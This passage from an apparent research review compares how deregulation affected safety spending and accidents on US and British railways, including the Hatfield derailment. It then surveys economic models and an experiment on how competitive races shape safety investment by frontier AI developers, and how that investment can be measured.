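Federal oversight was also increasing, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better finances. Congress had given the FRA broad powers over rail safety in 1970, and the agency wrote detailed track standards and hired inspectors to enforce them. According to Savage, the share of track they inspected began to rise sharply after 1978. Accidents caused by bad track began to fall at the same time, two years before the Staggers Act and about four years before track spending rose. Better finances after 1980 cannot explain the first part of that decline, although an earlier law had begun to loosen regulation in 1976.

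From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, inspections and track spending rose and fell together, so Savage doubts that statistics can separate their effects. Railroads credited their profits for the improvement in safety. Safety regulators told a House hearing in 1995 that the railroads "simply had the money" to respond to the FRA's demands. Inspections and profits could both have contributed, since an inspector can order a railroad to replace a worn rail, but a bankrupt railroad may be unable to pay for it.

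The Mercatus Center's *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* summarizes a study by Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin of the largest freight railroads from 1975 to 2013. The study attributed about 89 percent of the fall in the accident rate since 1978 to deregulation under the Staggers Act. Safety regulation seemed to help mainly before 1980, when railroads had weaker incentives of their own to prevent accidents.

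That figure is probably too high. Ellig and McLaughlin measured safety regulation by counting words such as "must" and "prohibited" in federal rules. This count does not show whether railroads obeyed the rules or how often inspectors visited, and Savage found that inspections rose alongside investment. The study's variable for the years after the Act could also reflect other changes of the 1980s.

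Clarke and Loeb (2005) modeled rail deaths from 1976 to 1992 separately for trespassers, people at crossings, and passengers and employees. Deregulation was associated with fewer deaths in all three groups, and they suspected that higher profits were the reason. They also found that spending on safety reduced deaths. But the deregulation variable may be capturing something else, because better track does little to protect trespassers walking on it.

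GAO could not link changes in the industry to changes in safety because the operating data covered only the largest freight railroads, while the accident data covered every railroad.

Despite these problems, rail helps separate the effects of deregulation from those of financial pressure. Airlines and large trucking firms lost pricing power after deregulation, while railroads gained it. If removing economic regulation were dangerous in itself, railroads should have become less safe. But rail is a poor test of what happens when many new rivals enter a market. The Staggers Act deregulated the industry only partially, as the Cato Institute notes, and mergers reduced the number of large railroads.

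Deregulation also changed how much freight went by road. Savage cites Kenneth Boyer's estimate that deregulating trucking and rail moved some freight from trains to trucks, which are more dangerous, and caused between 30 and 230 extra deaths a year. This could happen even if neither industry became less careful. Airline deregulation had the opposite effect, because cheaper fares moved people from cars to planes, which are safer.

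### Lean schedules and long trains

A newer dispute concerns profitable railroads. In the 1990s some began to adopt precision scheduled railroading, which runs trains on fixed schedules instead of holding them until enough loaded cars are available. Railroads have also been running longer trains, which need fewer crews to move the same freight. The National Academies had already begun studying trains longer than 7,500 feet when a 9,300-foot Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023.

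The National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024) found an increase in the rate of derailments that happen when crews and equipment fail to control the forces between cars. It did not conclude that long trains are always dangerous. The risk depends on planning, especially when a train combines different types of cars, according to Transport Topics' *Long Trains Pose Derailment Danger, Report Says*. E&E News' *Researchers press Congress, regulators to address danger of long trains* reported that accident rates had risen along with average train length at the four largest railroads, most of all at Norfolk Southern.

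According to Progressive Railroading, the railroads answered that main-line accidents per train-mile had fallen by 42 percent since 2000. *How the Railway Safety Act Risks Derailing Innovation* (Stout, 2026) likewise cites a fall of more than 38 percent in the overall accident rate over two decades. Stout works for a think tank that receives money from companies on both sides of the issues it covers. Accidents as a whole can become rarer while one type of derailment becomes more common, so these figures don't contradict the claim the railroads were answering.

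The choice of denominator matters too. Suppose a 200-car train is 50 percent more likely to derail on each mile than a 100-car train. Moving 200 cars then takes one train instead of two, so the total risk of a derailment falls by a quarter, even though the rate per train-mile has risen. The longer train would increase the number of derailments only if it were more than twice as likely to derail, though each derailment might do more damage. SMART-TD, the largest rail union, says in *Science finds that long trains derail more often again* that railroads are running fewer trains but having as many derailments as before. If so, the savings from running fewer trains have not made the public safer.

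Peter Madsen, whose airline study found more accidents near profit targets, has also studied train length and derailments. Railroads do not publish how many miles trains of each length travel, so Madsen and colleagues estimated the mix of train lengths from accidents that the trains did not cause. Richard Lyles, a transport engineer, told Scientific American that this method cannot produce a true derailment rate and that the general trend is more reliable than the specific odds.

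Congress has been considering stricter rules in the Railway Safety Act. Drawing on the Staggers experience, McLaughlin argues in *The Railway Safety Act Targets the Wrong Margin* that costly rules would leave railroads with less money for safety investments. This argument was strong in the 1970s, when railroads could not afford to maintain their track, but it is weaker for railroads that can. The dispute over long trains is about whether profitable railroads accept too much risk when they have other uses for their money.

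### British railways after privatization

Britain tried a different reform. From April 1994 the government divided British Rail, the national operator, into about 100 organizations and sold them. Critics feared that inexperienced companies would enter the industry and that safety information would fail to pass between them.

Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, tested this by fitting a trend to British Rail's accidents from 1967 onward and extending it past 1994. Savage did the same for US airlines, but Evans also calculated margins of error. Evans gives the results for the nine or ten years up to 2003 in *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which he wrote for the OECD.

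| Type of accident | Trend before privatization | Expected afterward | Actual | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a worker struck by a train | −3.6% a year | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | −5.0% a year | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | −1.5% a year | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) |
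| Significant train accidents, mostly not fatal | −4.3% a year | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) |

All four types of accident were less common than expected. The most informative result is for significant train accidents, which were 20 percent below the trend, far more than chance would explain. Fatal collisions and derailments were so rare that a true increase of as much as 74 percent would still fit the data. These accidents killed 59 people, compared with about 40 expected, because a collision at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 killed 31. That difference could easily be due to chance.

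Evans considers the figures strong evidence against the claim that privatization made railways more dangerous, but he does not claim that it made them safer. Oversight had increased here as well. The Railway Inspectorate grew from about 35 staff in the 1980s to about 70 by the time privatization began, partly in preparation for it. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, reports a similar result for Japan, which privatized its national railway in 1987. There were 331 train accidents over the next twenty years, compared with an expected 452, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

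### The Hatfield derailment

On October 17, 2000, a train traveling at 185 kilometers an hour derailed near Hatfield, north of London, killing four people and injuring more than 70. A rail had shattered because of fatigue cracks. Rail Magazine's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* reports that the defects had been noticed 11 months earlier and that the rail was due for replacement.

Railtrack, a private company, owned the track and paid a contractor, Balfour Beatty, to maintain it. The official investigation found that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage inspection and maintenance properly and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. Railtrack had passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to its contractors. One of its quality managers told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety." A company cannot check a contractor's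 work without understanding that work, and the Office of Technology Assessment had warned of this risk when airlines outsourced their maintenance.

*Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, an engineer's case study by Kemp, argues that the investigation missed a deeper cause. Cracks of this kind depend on both the train and the track, including the weight on each wheel, the shape of the wheel and the stiffness of the suspension. After privatization, leasing companies owned the trains, other companies ran them, and Railtrack owned the rails. Train designers could save money or make a train more accessible to wheelchairs without considering how much faster the rails would crack. No company was responsible for the combined result. An American freight railroad owns both its track and its locomotives, so it has a reason to weigh the cost of one against the cost of the other.

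Money was also part of the problem. Kemp argues that the track needed far more maintenance than anyone had planned for at privatization or included in Balfour Beatty's budget. Railtrack went bankrupt after the crash. Its government-owned successor, Network Rail, replaced and repaired rails more intensively than either Railtrack or British Rail had, with a 200 percent increase in public subsidy. Evans (2020) reports in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* that by the end of 2019 Britain had gone twelve calendar years without a fatal train collision, derailment or overrun. Much of that record was achieved with publicly owned track and far more money, so it is weak evidence for the original privatization.

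Hatfield does not prove that British Rail would have been safer. Kemp admits that British Rail had never managed the contact between wheels and rails particularly well and had not included this type of cracking in its specifications for new trains. Evans accepts that Hatfield might not have happened under British Rail, but says other accidents might have. Investigating a crash that a reform may have caused cannot show how many others the reform prevented. Hatfield is therefore more useful for understanding how divided responsibility can fail than for estimating how often it does.

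### Margins, spending and accidents in each industry

The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik reviewed 25 studies of transport deregulation, most of them about roads or aviation, and found no sign that it had made transport less safe overall. The industries studied had very different finances. Governments also strengthened safety oversight around the time of each reform, although the number of US airline inspectors fell at first.

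| Industry | Change in margins | Change in safety spending | Change in accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Very poor in the early 1980s, partly because of recession and fuel prices | Maintenance fell as a share of costs until 1982, then mostly recovered | No clear break in the long-term trend, but total accidents per departure leveled off |
| US trucking | Fell from 6.0 to 3.6 percent at the 20 largest firms, 1980–85 | No direct measure, but driver wages fell | Fatal crashes per mile fell by about half, faster than for all vehicles |
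| US railroads | Return on investment rose from about 2 to about 7 percent; effect on operating margins uncertain | Investment per mile of track rose from 1982, partly because there was less track | Train accidents per train-mile fell by 70 percent, 1976–95 |
| British railways | No comparable figure; Railtrack went bankrupt after Hatfield | Too little budgeted for track maintenance before Hatfield, much more afterward | Below British Rail's earlier trend in all four categories |

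## What models and experiments predict about safety in an AI race

Transport firms mainly had to spend money on safety, but for a developer in an AI race, safety also takes time. Holding a model back for more testing may let a rival reach the market first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Most of economists' formal models of this trade-off predict that racing makes AI more dangerous, but in some, competitors slow down or invest more in safety under certain conditions.

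### Adding the cost of delay to the spending example

In the earlier example, a firm spent s million dollars on safety and had a probability of 0.10 × e^(−s/10) of an accident that would cost it L million. Suppose each $1 million of safety work also costs the firm d million in lost position, meaning future profits that go to rivals who arrive sooner. The firm now minimizes:

(1 + d) × s + 0.10 × e^(−s/10) × L

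The firm's best choice of safety spending is s = 10 × ln(L / (100 × (1 + d))), or zero if that number is negative. If an accident would cost $500 million and each dollar spent on safety also loses the firm a dollar's worth of position (d = 1), its spending falls from the earlier $16.1 million to $9.2 million, and the probability of an accident doubles from 2 to 4 percent. At d = 4, the firm would spend nothing.

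The rival gains whatever position the firm loses, so the industry loses nothing overall. If two identical firms each spend $9.2 million on safety, neither gets ahead, and each faces $29.2 million in safety spending and expected accident costs. That total would fall to $26.1 million per firm if both spent $16.1 million, and still neither would be ahead. Both would prefer this, but either could then gain about $3.9 million by cutting its own spending to $9.2 million and pulling ahead.

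### The original model of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first well-known model of safety in an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In the model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI system, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing.

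Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, so its score (capability minus safety) is 0.3. A weaker team with a capability of 0.5 can win by choosing a safety level of 0.1, for a score of 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 90 percent. The stronger team expects this, so it has a reason to cut safety too. The pressure to cut safety is weaker when teams differ widely in capability, because a strong team then gives up a smaller share of its score to be safe.

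Each team in this model chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. The model also leaves out customers, regulators and budgets. Several models published in 2026 add some of these features.

### More developers and more resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

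If more firms divide the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. In a crowded enough market, firms keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that succeeds. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, reports their explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

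An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of two firms 100, and otherwise brings the winner 100. A firm certain to win the race would expect a payoff of 40 − 60 = −20. A firm with an even chance of winning expects 20 − 60 = −40. If it drops out and its rival carries on with the same risk, it expects −60, so it stays in the race. Both firms would be better off if neither built AGI. But if one firm's departure reduced the risk below 40 percent, that firm would do better by leaving.

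In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can reduce the risk of catastrophe because developers put some of them into safety. They increase the risk once the number of firms passes the point at which AGI's expected value turns negative. Limiting every developer's computing power could therefore increase the risk if there are only a few developers.

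An earlier paper by one of the three economists, Polborn (2025), reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, inspired by the American and German nuclear programs of the Second World War, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but each additional one makes the competitors less reckless. This is probably because a competitor with many rivals is less likely to win, so it gains less from taking a risk that could destroy everything. Whether a crowded race is more dangerous than a race between two developers thus depends on details of the model, such as whether new entrants split a fixed pool of resources.

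### Deploying too early or waiting too long

A developer also has to decide when a finished model is safe enough to release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this decision with two firms and two periods. Each firm can deploy its AI product immediately or spend the first period on beta testing, which gives an imperfect signal of whether the product is safe. An unsafe product can cause a catastrophe, and the firm pays for only part of the harm. Deployment reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. A firm that deploys before its rival gets a larger share of the market.

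Choi and colleagues assume that a firm deploying early would, on average, lose money in the first period. If testing is perfect, the firms learn nothing extra by deploying, so they would earn more in total by waiting. Both may still deploy early, because each wants the first mover's market share.

This race is more likely when the firms' products have similar flaws. Getting ahead of a rival is valuable only if the rival's product is also safe, since an unsafe one would leave the market anyway. Suppose each product has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A firm with a safe product will then face a safe rival 80 percent of the time if the products' risks are unrelated, but always if they share every flaw. Developers that use similar methods therefore have more reason to rush.

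Firms can also wait too long when their products have similar flaws, because each can learn about its own product by watching its rival deploy, without taking the risk itself. If beta tests are imprecise, the two firms might earn more in total by deploying early and learning quickly, but each would rather let the other go first. For a given first-mover advantage, firms deploy too early when the product is fairly unlikely to be unsafe and too late when it is more likely to be unsafe. When the probability is higher still, neither firm deploys early, which also maximizes their joint profit.

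"Too late" means too late for the firms' profits, and the public might still be better off waiting. The model also assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that its developer can no longer control.

Making firms liable for harm would not be enough to stop them from rushing. In the model, liability gives the firms as a group the right incentive if the share of the harm they pay for equals the share of the benefits they receive. If customers gain twice as much as the firms earn, the firms should pay for one-third of the harm. But each firm would still want to release its product before its rival, so a regulator might also have to control when firms can release their products.

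### When shared danger can stop a race

A disaster that would ruin every developer gives each one a selfish reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, examine when that reason is strong enough to make them do so. In their model, two firms each develop a technology until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Until both firms have stopped, development creates a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. This risk depends only on the more advanced technology.

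Suppose another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 10 percent but carry a 15 percent chance of disaster. Each firm would want to stop if its rival did, but not otherwise, because stopping alone would not remove the risk and would let the rival get ahead.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the firms solve this problem, because one can stop first knowing that its rival will notice and follow. They develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if its rival's technology were frozen.

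Slow detection can undo this result. Each firm would rather stop only after confirming that the other has stopped, and if confirmation takes long enough, they may race until disaster is certain. Distrust can have the same effect, because a firm gains little by stopping if it expects its rival never to stop. Faster detection usually helps, but it also makes waiting for proof less risky, so at moderate levels of trust a small improvement in monitoring can make an early stop harder to achieve.

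In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the two firms slow down, pause and restart. Safety research steadily raises a threshold below which AI is safe, but more slowly than the firms can advance at full speed. Above the threshold, the danger is either constant or grows with the distance from it. The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can advance together along the threshold. If one firm gets ahead, the other races to catch up, which reduces the benefit of breaking away.

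In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ per year. Let m be the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race, and let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Two firms that start level at the threshold both earn more by pacing when:

λ > (1 − g) × m

If racing would make profits grow by 20 percent a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, racing is worth more than pacing only when the hazard is below 10 percent a year. With a discount rate of 25 percent, pacing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.10), or 6.7 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.20 + λ), where λ is the annual hazard. That is 10 times current annual profit at a hazard of 5 percent and 5 times at 15 percent.

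Firms that prefer to pace may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the hazard is low. At intermediate hazards, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do, while at high hazards only pacing can sustain itself. A firm with a clear lead determines the danger by itself, and if the hazard is high enough, it would rather pause than keep racing, even while its rival catches up.

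Faster safety research and greater patience among firms make pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a developer that can hide its newest models until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

These papers give the best theoretical reason to doubt that an AI race must end badly, and neither assumes that companies are altruistic. But both assume that firms know how dangerous the technology is. A developer that believed the hazard was 5 percent a year when it was really 15 percent would race when it should have slowed down. The argument also applies only to disasters that would ruin the developer, so it gives a company no reason to slow down over harm that falls mainly on other people and leaves its own profits intact.

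### How much racing comes from the prize

A developer may go too fast because it wants the prize for being first, or because it ignores the danger it creates for others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much each contributes. The model follows three developers from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

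A slower developer has more time to learn about safety before its AI becomes very capable. If a catastrophe happens at any of the three developers, all three lose their businesses. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

By Gan's figures, a month of delay lowers a developer's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, with 0.25 percent due to later profits and 2.5 percent due to worse odds of winning the prize. Delay also reduces the cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), but each of the three developers counts only its own third of that benefit. A month of delay is therefore worthwhile to a developer only if it reduces H by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083.

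A rule that slowed all three equally would not change their odds of winning, and it would take account of the danger to all of them. A month of delay would then be worthwhile even if it reduced H by only 0.0025.

| What makes developers go faster | Cut in H needed to justify a month of delay | Computing power used for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize and ignoring harm to rivals | 0.083 | 50% | 75% |
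| The prize only | 0.028 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Ignoring harm to rivals only | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the prize first cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If developers already took account of the harm to their rivals, removing the prize would cut the probability from 33 to 6 percent, closing only 39 percent of the same gap. The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

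These percentages describe a scenario and do not measure how real developers behave. Gan took the 75 percent probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set how strongly the prize depends on speed so that the model produced that share. If the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent, the prize explains only 44 percent of the gap on average. Below about 12 percent, no prize of this kind can produce the assumed share.

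The model also leaves out losses to the public and counts only harm to rivals as harm to others, so even the common rule may allow developers to go faster than society would want.

Developers in the model respond to better safety research by speeding up. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing developers would also spend more on capability research, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent. A developer's safety budget is therefore an incomplete measure of how careful it is, since it could use the added protection to go faster.

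The model also suggests that one careful developer would have a limited effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, if one developer slows to the speed the common rule would set, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one a rule binding all three would achieve. For the same reason, Gan expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but leaves each company free to choose its own pace.

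Adding developers speeds up the race in the main version of the model. Two developers would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, three would spend 50 percent and four would spend the maximum of 95 percent. Each new developer brings its own computing power, so this result does not come from dividing a fixed pool. However, the result depends on how much danger each new developer adds. If each adds as much as the existing ones, the incentive to pursue the prize is strongest with three developers and then weakens, somewhat as in Polborn's model. The total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because more developers could cause a catastrophe.

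### Competing for customers on safety

The models discussed so far all concern catastrophes. Many AI failures are smaller and hurt the company that uses the AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers competing firms that build products on one provider's language model. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. Each firm can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

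Competition makes these firms spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take sales from its rivals. Each firm counts those sales as a gain, although the industry gains much less. In the AI race models, by contrast, the desire to take business from rivals makes developers less careful.

Competition also shrinks each firm's sales, which reduces its benefit from preventing accidents. Tsoy's formulas illustrate the size of both effects. Suppose the firms sell very similar products (a substitutability of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the added cost of accidents. If the firms do some of the safety training themselves, a model used by one of two competitors gets about 35 percent more of it than would maximize industry profit. With five competitors, the model gets about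 twice the profit-maximizing amount, but 21 percent less than with two. More competition can thus reduce each firm's safety spending even while that spending exceeds what would maximize industry profit.

The provider's safety work benefits every firm that uses its model, so it has more reason to invest when many firms use it. But it has to bargain with each firm over fees and captures only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. If enough firms use the model, the provider may do so much safety training that the firms do none of their own.

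This result is a counterexample to the claim that competition always reduces safety, but it applies to a different kind of competition. The main model has only one provider, so frontier developers do not race each other. Safety training also causes no delay that could make a firm lose its lead, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The result is most relevant to failures that business customers notice and bear the cost of, such as a chatbot that insults people or gives unreliable advice.

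### An experiment with paired players

People may behave differently from the perfectly calculating firms that economists model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The choices also paid small amounts in each round:

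| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

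Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent and the group with a maximum risk of 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose it less often at the higher risk. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

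The prize probably explains why so many players took chances even when the maximum risk was highest. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 9 units plus half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize by half a step, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and would expect to earn about 99.

After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. A second analysis allowed for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play than others. There, a rival's Unsafe choice was associated with odds only about 1.3 times as high among players who had just chosen Safe, and the result narrowly missed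 statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players liked taking risks.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 percent. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that combined all these situations found no clear effect of falling behind.

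The experiment also cannot show whether competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. A comparison group developing the technology alone, with the same payments for speed, would have helped test this.

Like companies, the players had to choose between speed and safety while watching a rival do the same. That similarity is important, but the others are limited. A player risked a few pounds for about twenty minutes, while a company has managers, investors and lawyers who may restrain it or push it harder. Players had no customers to lose and no regulator to satisfy. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas a serious AI accident could also hurt rivals and the public. The experiment is modest evidence that people match a rival's risky behavior, but very little evidence about how often a frontier developer would do so.

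### Assumptions that decide the result

In the spending example, competition can change both the loss a developer would bear from an accident (L) and the cost of delay (d). It raises safety spending only if it increases L by a larger percentage than it increases 1 + d.

| Situation | L ($ million) | d | Safety spending ($ million) | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost of delay | 500 | 0 | 16.1 | 2.0% |
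| Safety work causes delay | 500 | 1 | 9.2 | 4.0% |
| It causes delay, but customers would leave after an accident | 800 | 1 | 13.9 | 2.5% |
| It causes delay, and bankruptcy caps the loss | 200 | 1 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Safety work makes the product more competitive | 500 | −0.5 | 23.0 | 1.0% |

The assumption about delay probably matters most. Some safety work, such as months of testing before a release, slows a developer down. Other work makes a model more reliable and easier to sell, so d could be close to zero or even negative for that work. A developer might therefore invest heavily in preventing errors that annoy customers and very little in preventing a rare disaster.

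As with airlines, the size of L depends on who notices an accident and who pays for it. If a catastrophe would destroy the developer, L is large, but it can't exceed the developer's value, however much harm the public suffers. L affects managers' decisions only if they believe the accident could happen.

The example treats d as fixed, but d depends on what rivals do. A developer loses little by being cautious if rivals can see it slow down and are willing to follow, but much more if they work in secret or would never slow down. The number of rivals has no consistent effect across the models, because an extra developer can intensify the race, divide resources among more developers or reduce everyone's chance of winning. None of the models estimates L or d from what companies spend.

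## Measuring safety investment at AI developers

Economists studying airline deregulation had records of what individual airlines spent on maintenance, but nobody has comparable records for AI developers. The public evidence consists of a few figures that companies chose to publish, along with their policy changes, pauses and delayed releases. It suggests that developers react to dangerous incidents and worry about falling behind, but it isn't enough to measure the effect of competition on their safety investment.

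### Computing power

The best public figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing power from July 13 to 20, 2026, compared with about 12 percent for AI-driven research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). One week may not be typical, and Anthropic sorted the work using best-effort labels (Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models, so the share does not measure its total safety effort (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

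Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of computing power rather than of its budget, so the share of its budget that goes to safety may be closer to a third.

A share can also fall while the total rises. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing power and infrastructure quadrupled in a year, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose, with invented shares, that a developer's research computing power grew just as fast while the part it used for safety fell from 10 to 6 percent:

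| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing power (units) | 100 | 400 |
| Safety share | 10% | 6% |
| Used for safety | 10 | 24 |
| Used for other research | 90 | 376 |

The company could truthfully claim that it had more than doubled its safety research, and a critic could reply that its other research had grown more than fourfold. Safety's share of research is the better measure if each stronger model needs new safety work, while the total amount of safety research is better if a safety technique keeps working on later models.

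More computing power also buys less and less safety. In Gan's model, a developer that uses s percent of its computing power for safety research gains safety knowledge at a rate of:

0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/5)

The rate of learning is 1 when the share is 5 percent, 1.21 at 10 percent and 1.5 at 20 percent, so quadrupling the share speeds up learning by only 50 percent. Half of the learning at a 5 percent share needs no dedicated computing power, for example because a developer can study models that customers already use. These are assumptions, and nobody has established the real relationship between the share and the rate.

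Some work is both safety and capability research, such as training a model to stay within its instructions. Gan points out that legitimate safety research can advance capability and is hard to tell apart from capability research. A company could therefore raise its reported safety share by relabeling work it would have done anyway.

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known pledge of computing power, promising 20 percent of what it had secured by then, over four years, to superintelligence alignment. This research aims to ensure that AI far more capable than people does what people intend. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both team leaders left. People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that it had never received the promised computing power.

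The promised amount was fixed, so even if OpenAI had kept the promise, that amount would have become a smaller share of its total computing power as the total grew. If the total had grown fourfold a year, 20 percent of the 2023 total would have been 5 percent of the total a year later and just over 1 percent the year after that.

### Money and staff

There seems to be no public figure for what any frontier developer spends on safety overall. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, does not appear to give one. The filing states that Anthropic has a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI, but that duty does not set a safety budget. According to Gan, the filing also describes how Anthropic plans its computing power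 "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Accounts kept that way cannot separate safety costs from other costs.

The July estimate gives a rough upper limit on what Anthropic spent on computing power for safety work in the second quarter. If all of its $5.56 billion of computing power had gone to research, and the July week was typical, safety work would have used 6 percent of it, or about $330 million. Revenue that quarter was about $11.6 billion, judging by figures in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the limit is about 3 percent of revenue. The true cost of the computing power was lower because some of it served customers, but the calculation leaves out the salaries of safety staff.

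Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A shortage of cash may explain poor safety at small airlines and at the railroads of the 1970s, but it can't explain a low safety budget at Anthropic. Computing power is scarcer than money there. Anthropic states that demand for it has historically exceeded what the company had available, so a chip used for safety research can't be used to train a better model or serve a customer.

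Comparable counts of safety staff do not seem to exist either, and they would be hard to interpret. An engineer who cuts training computers off from the internet makes harm less likely but may belong to a security team rather than a safety team. AI also does more of the work that employees used to do. Anthropic estimates that its AI model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If Claude helps safety researchers too, a safety team of the same size can do more. But other teams can also build dangerous capabilities faster, which gives the safety team more to do.

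### Testing time and published research

In the race models, the main disadvantage of safety work is delay, but developers do not seem to publish a consistent record of how long they test each AI model before release.

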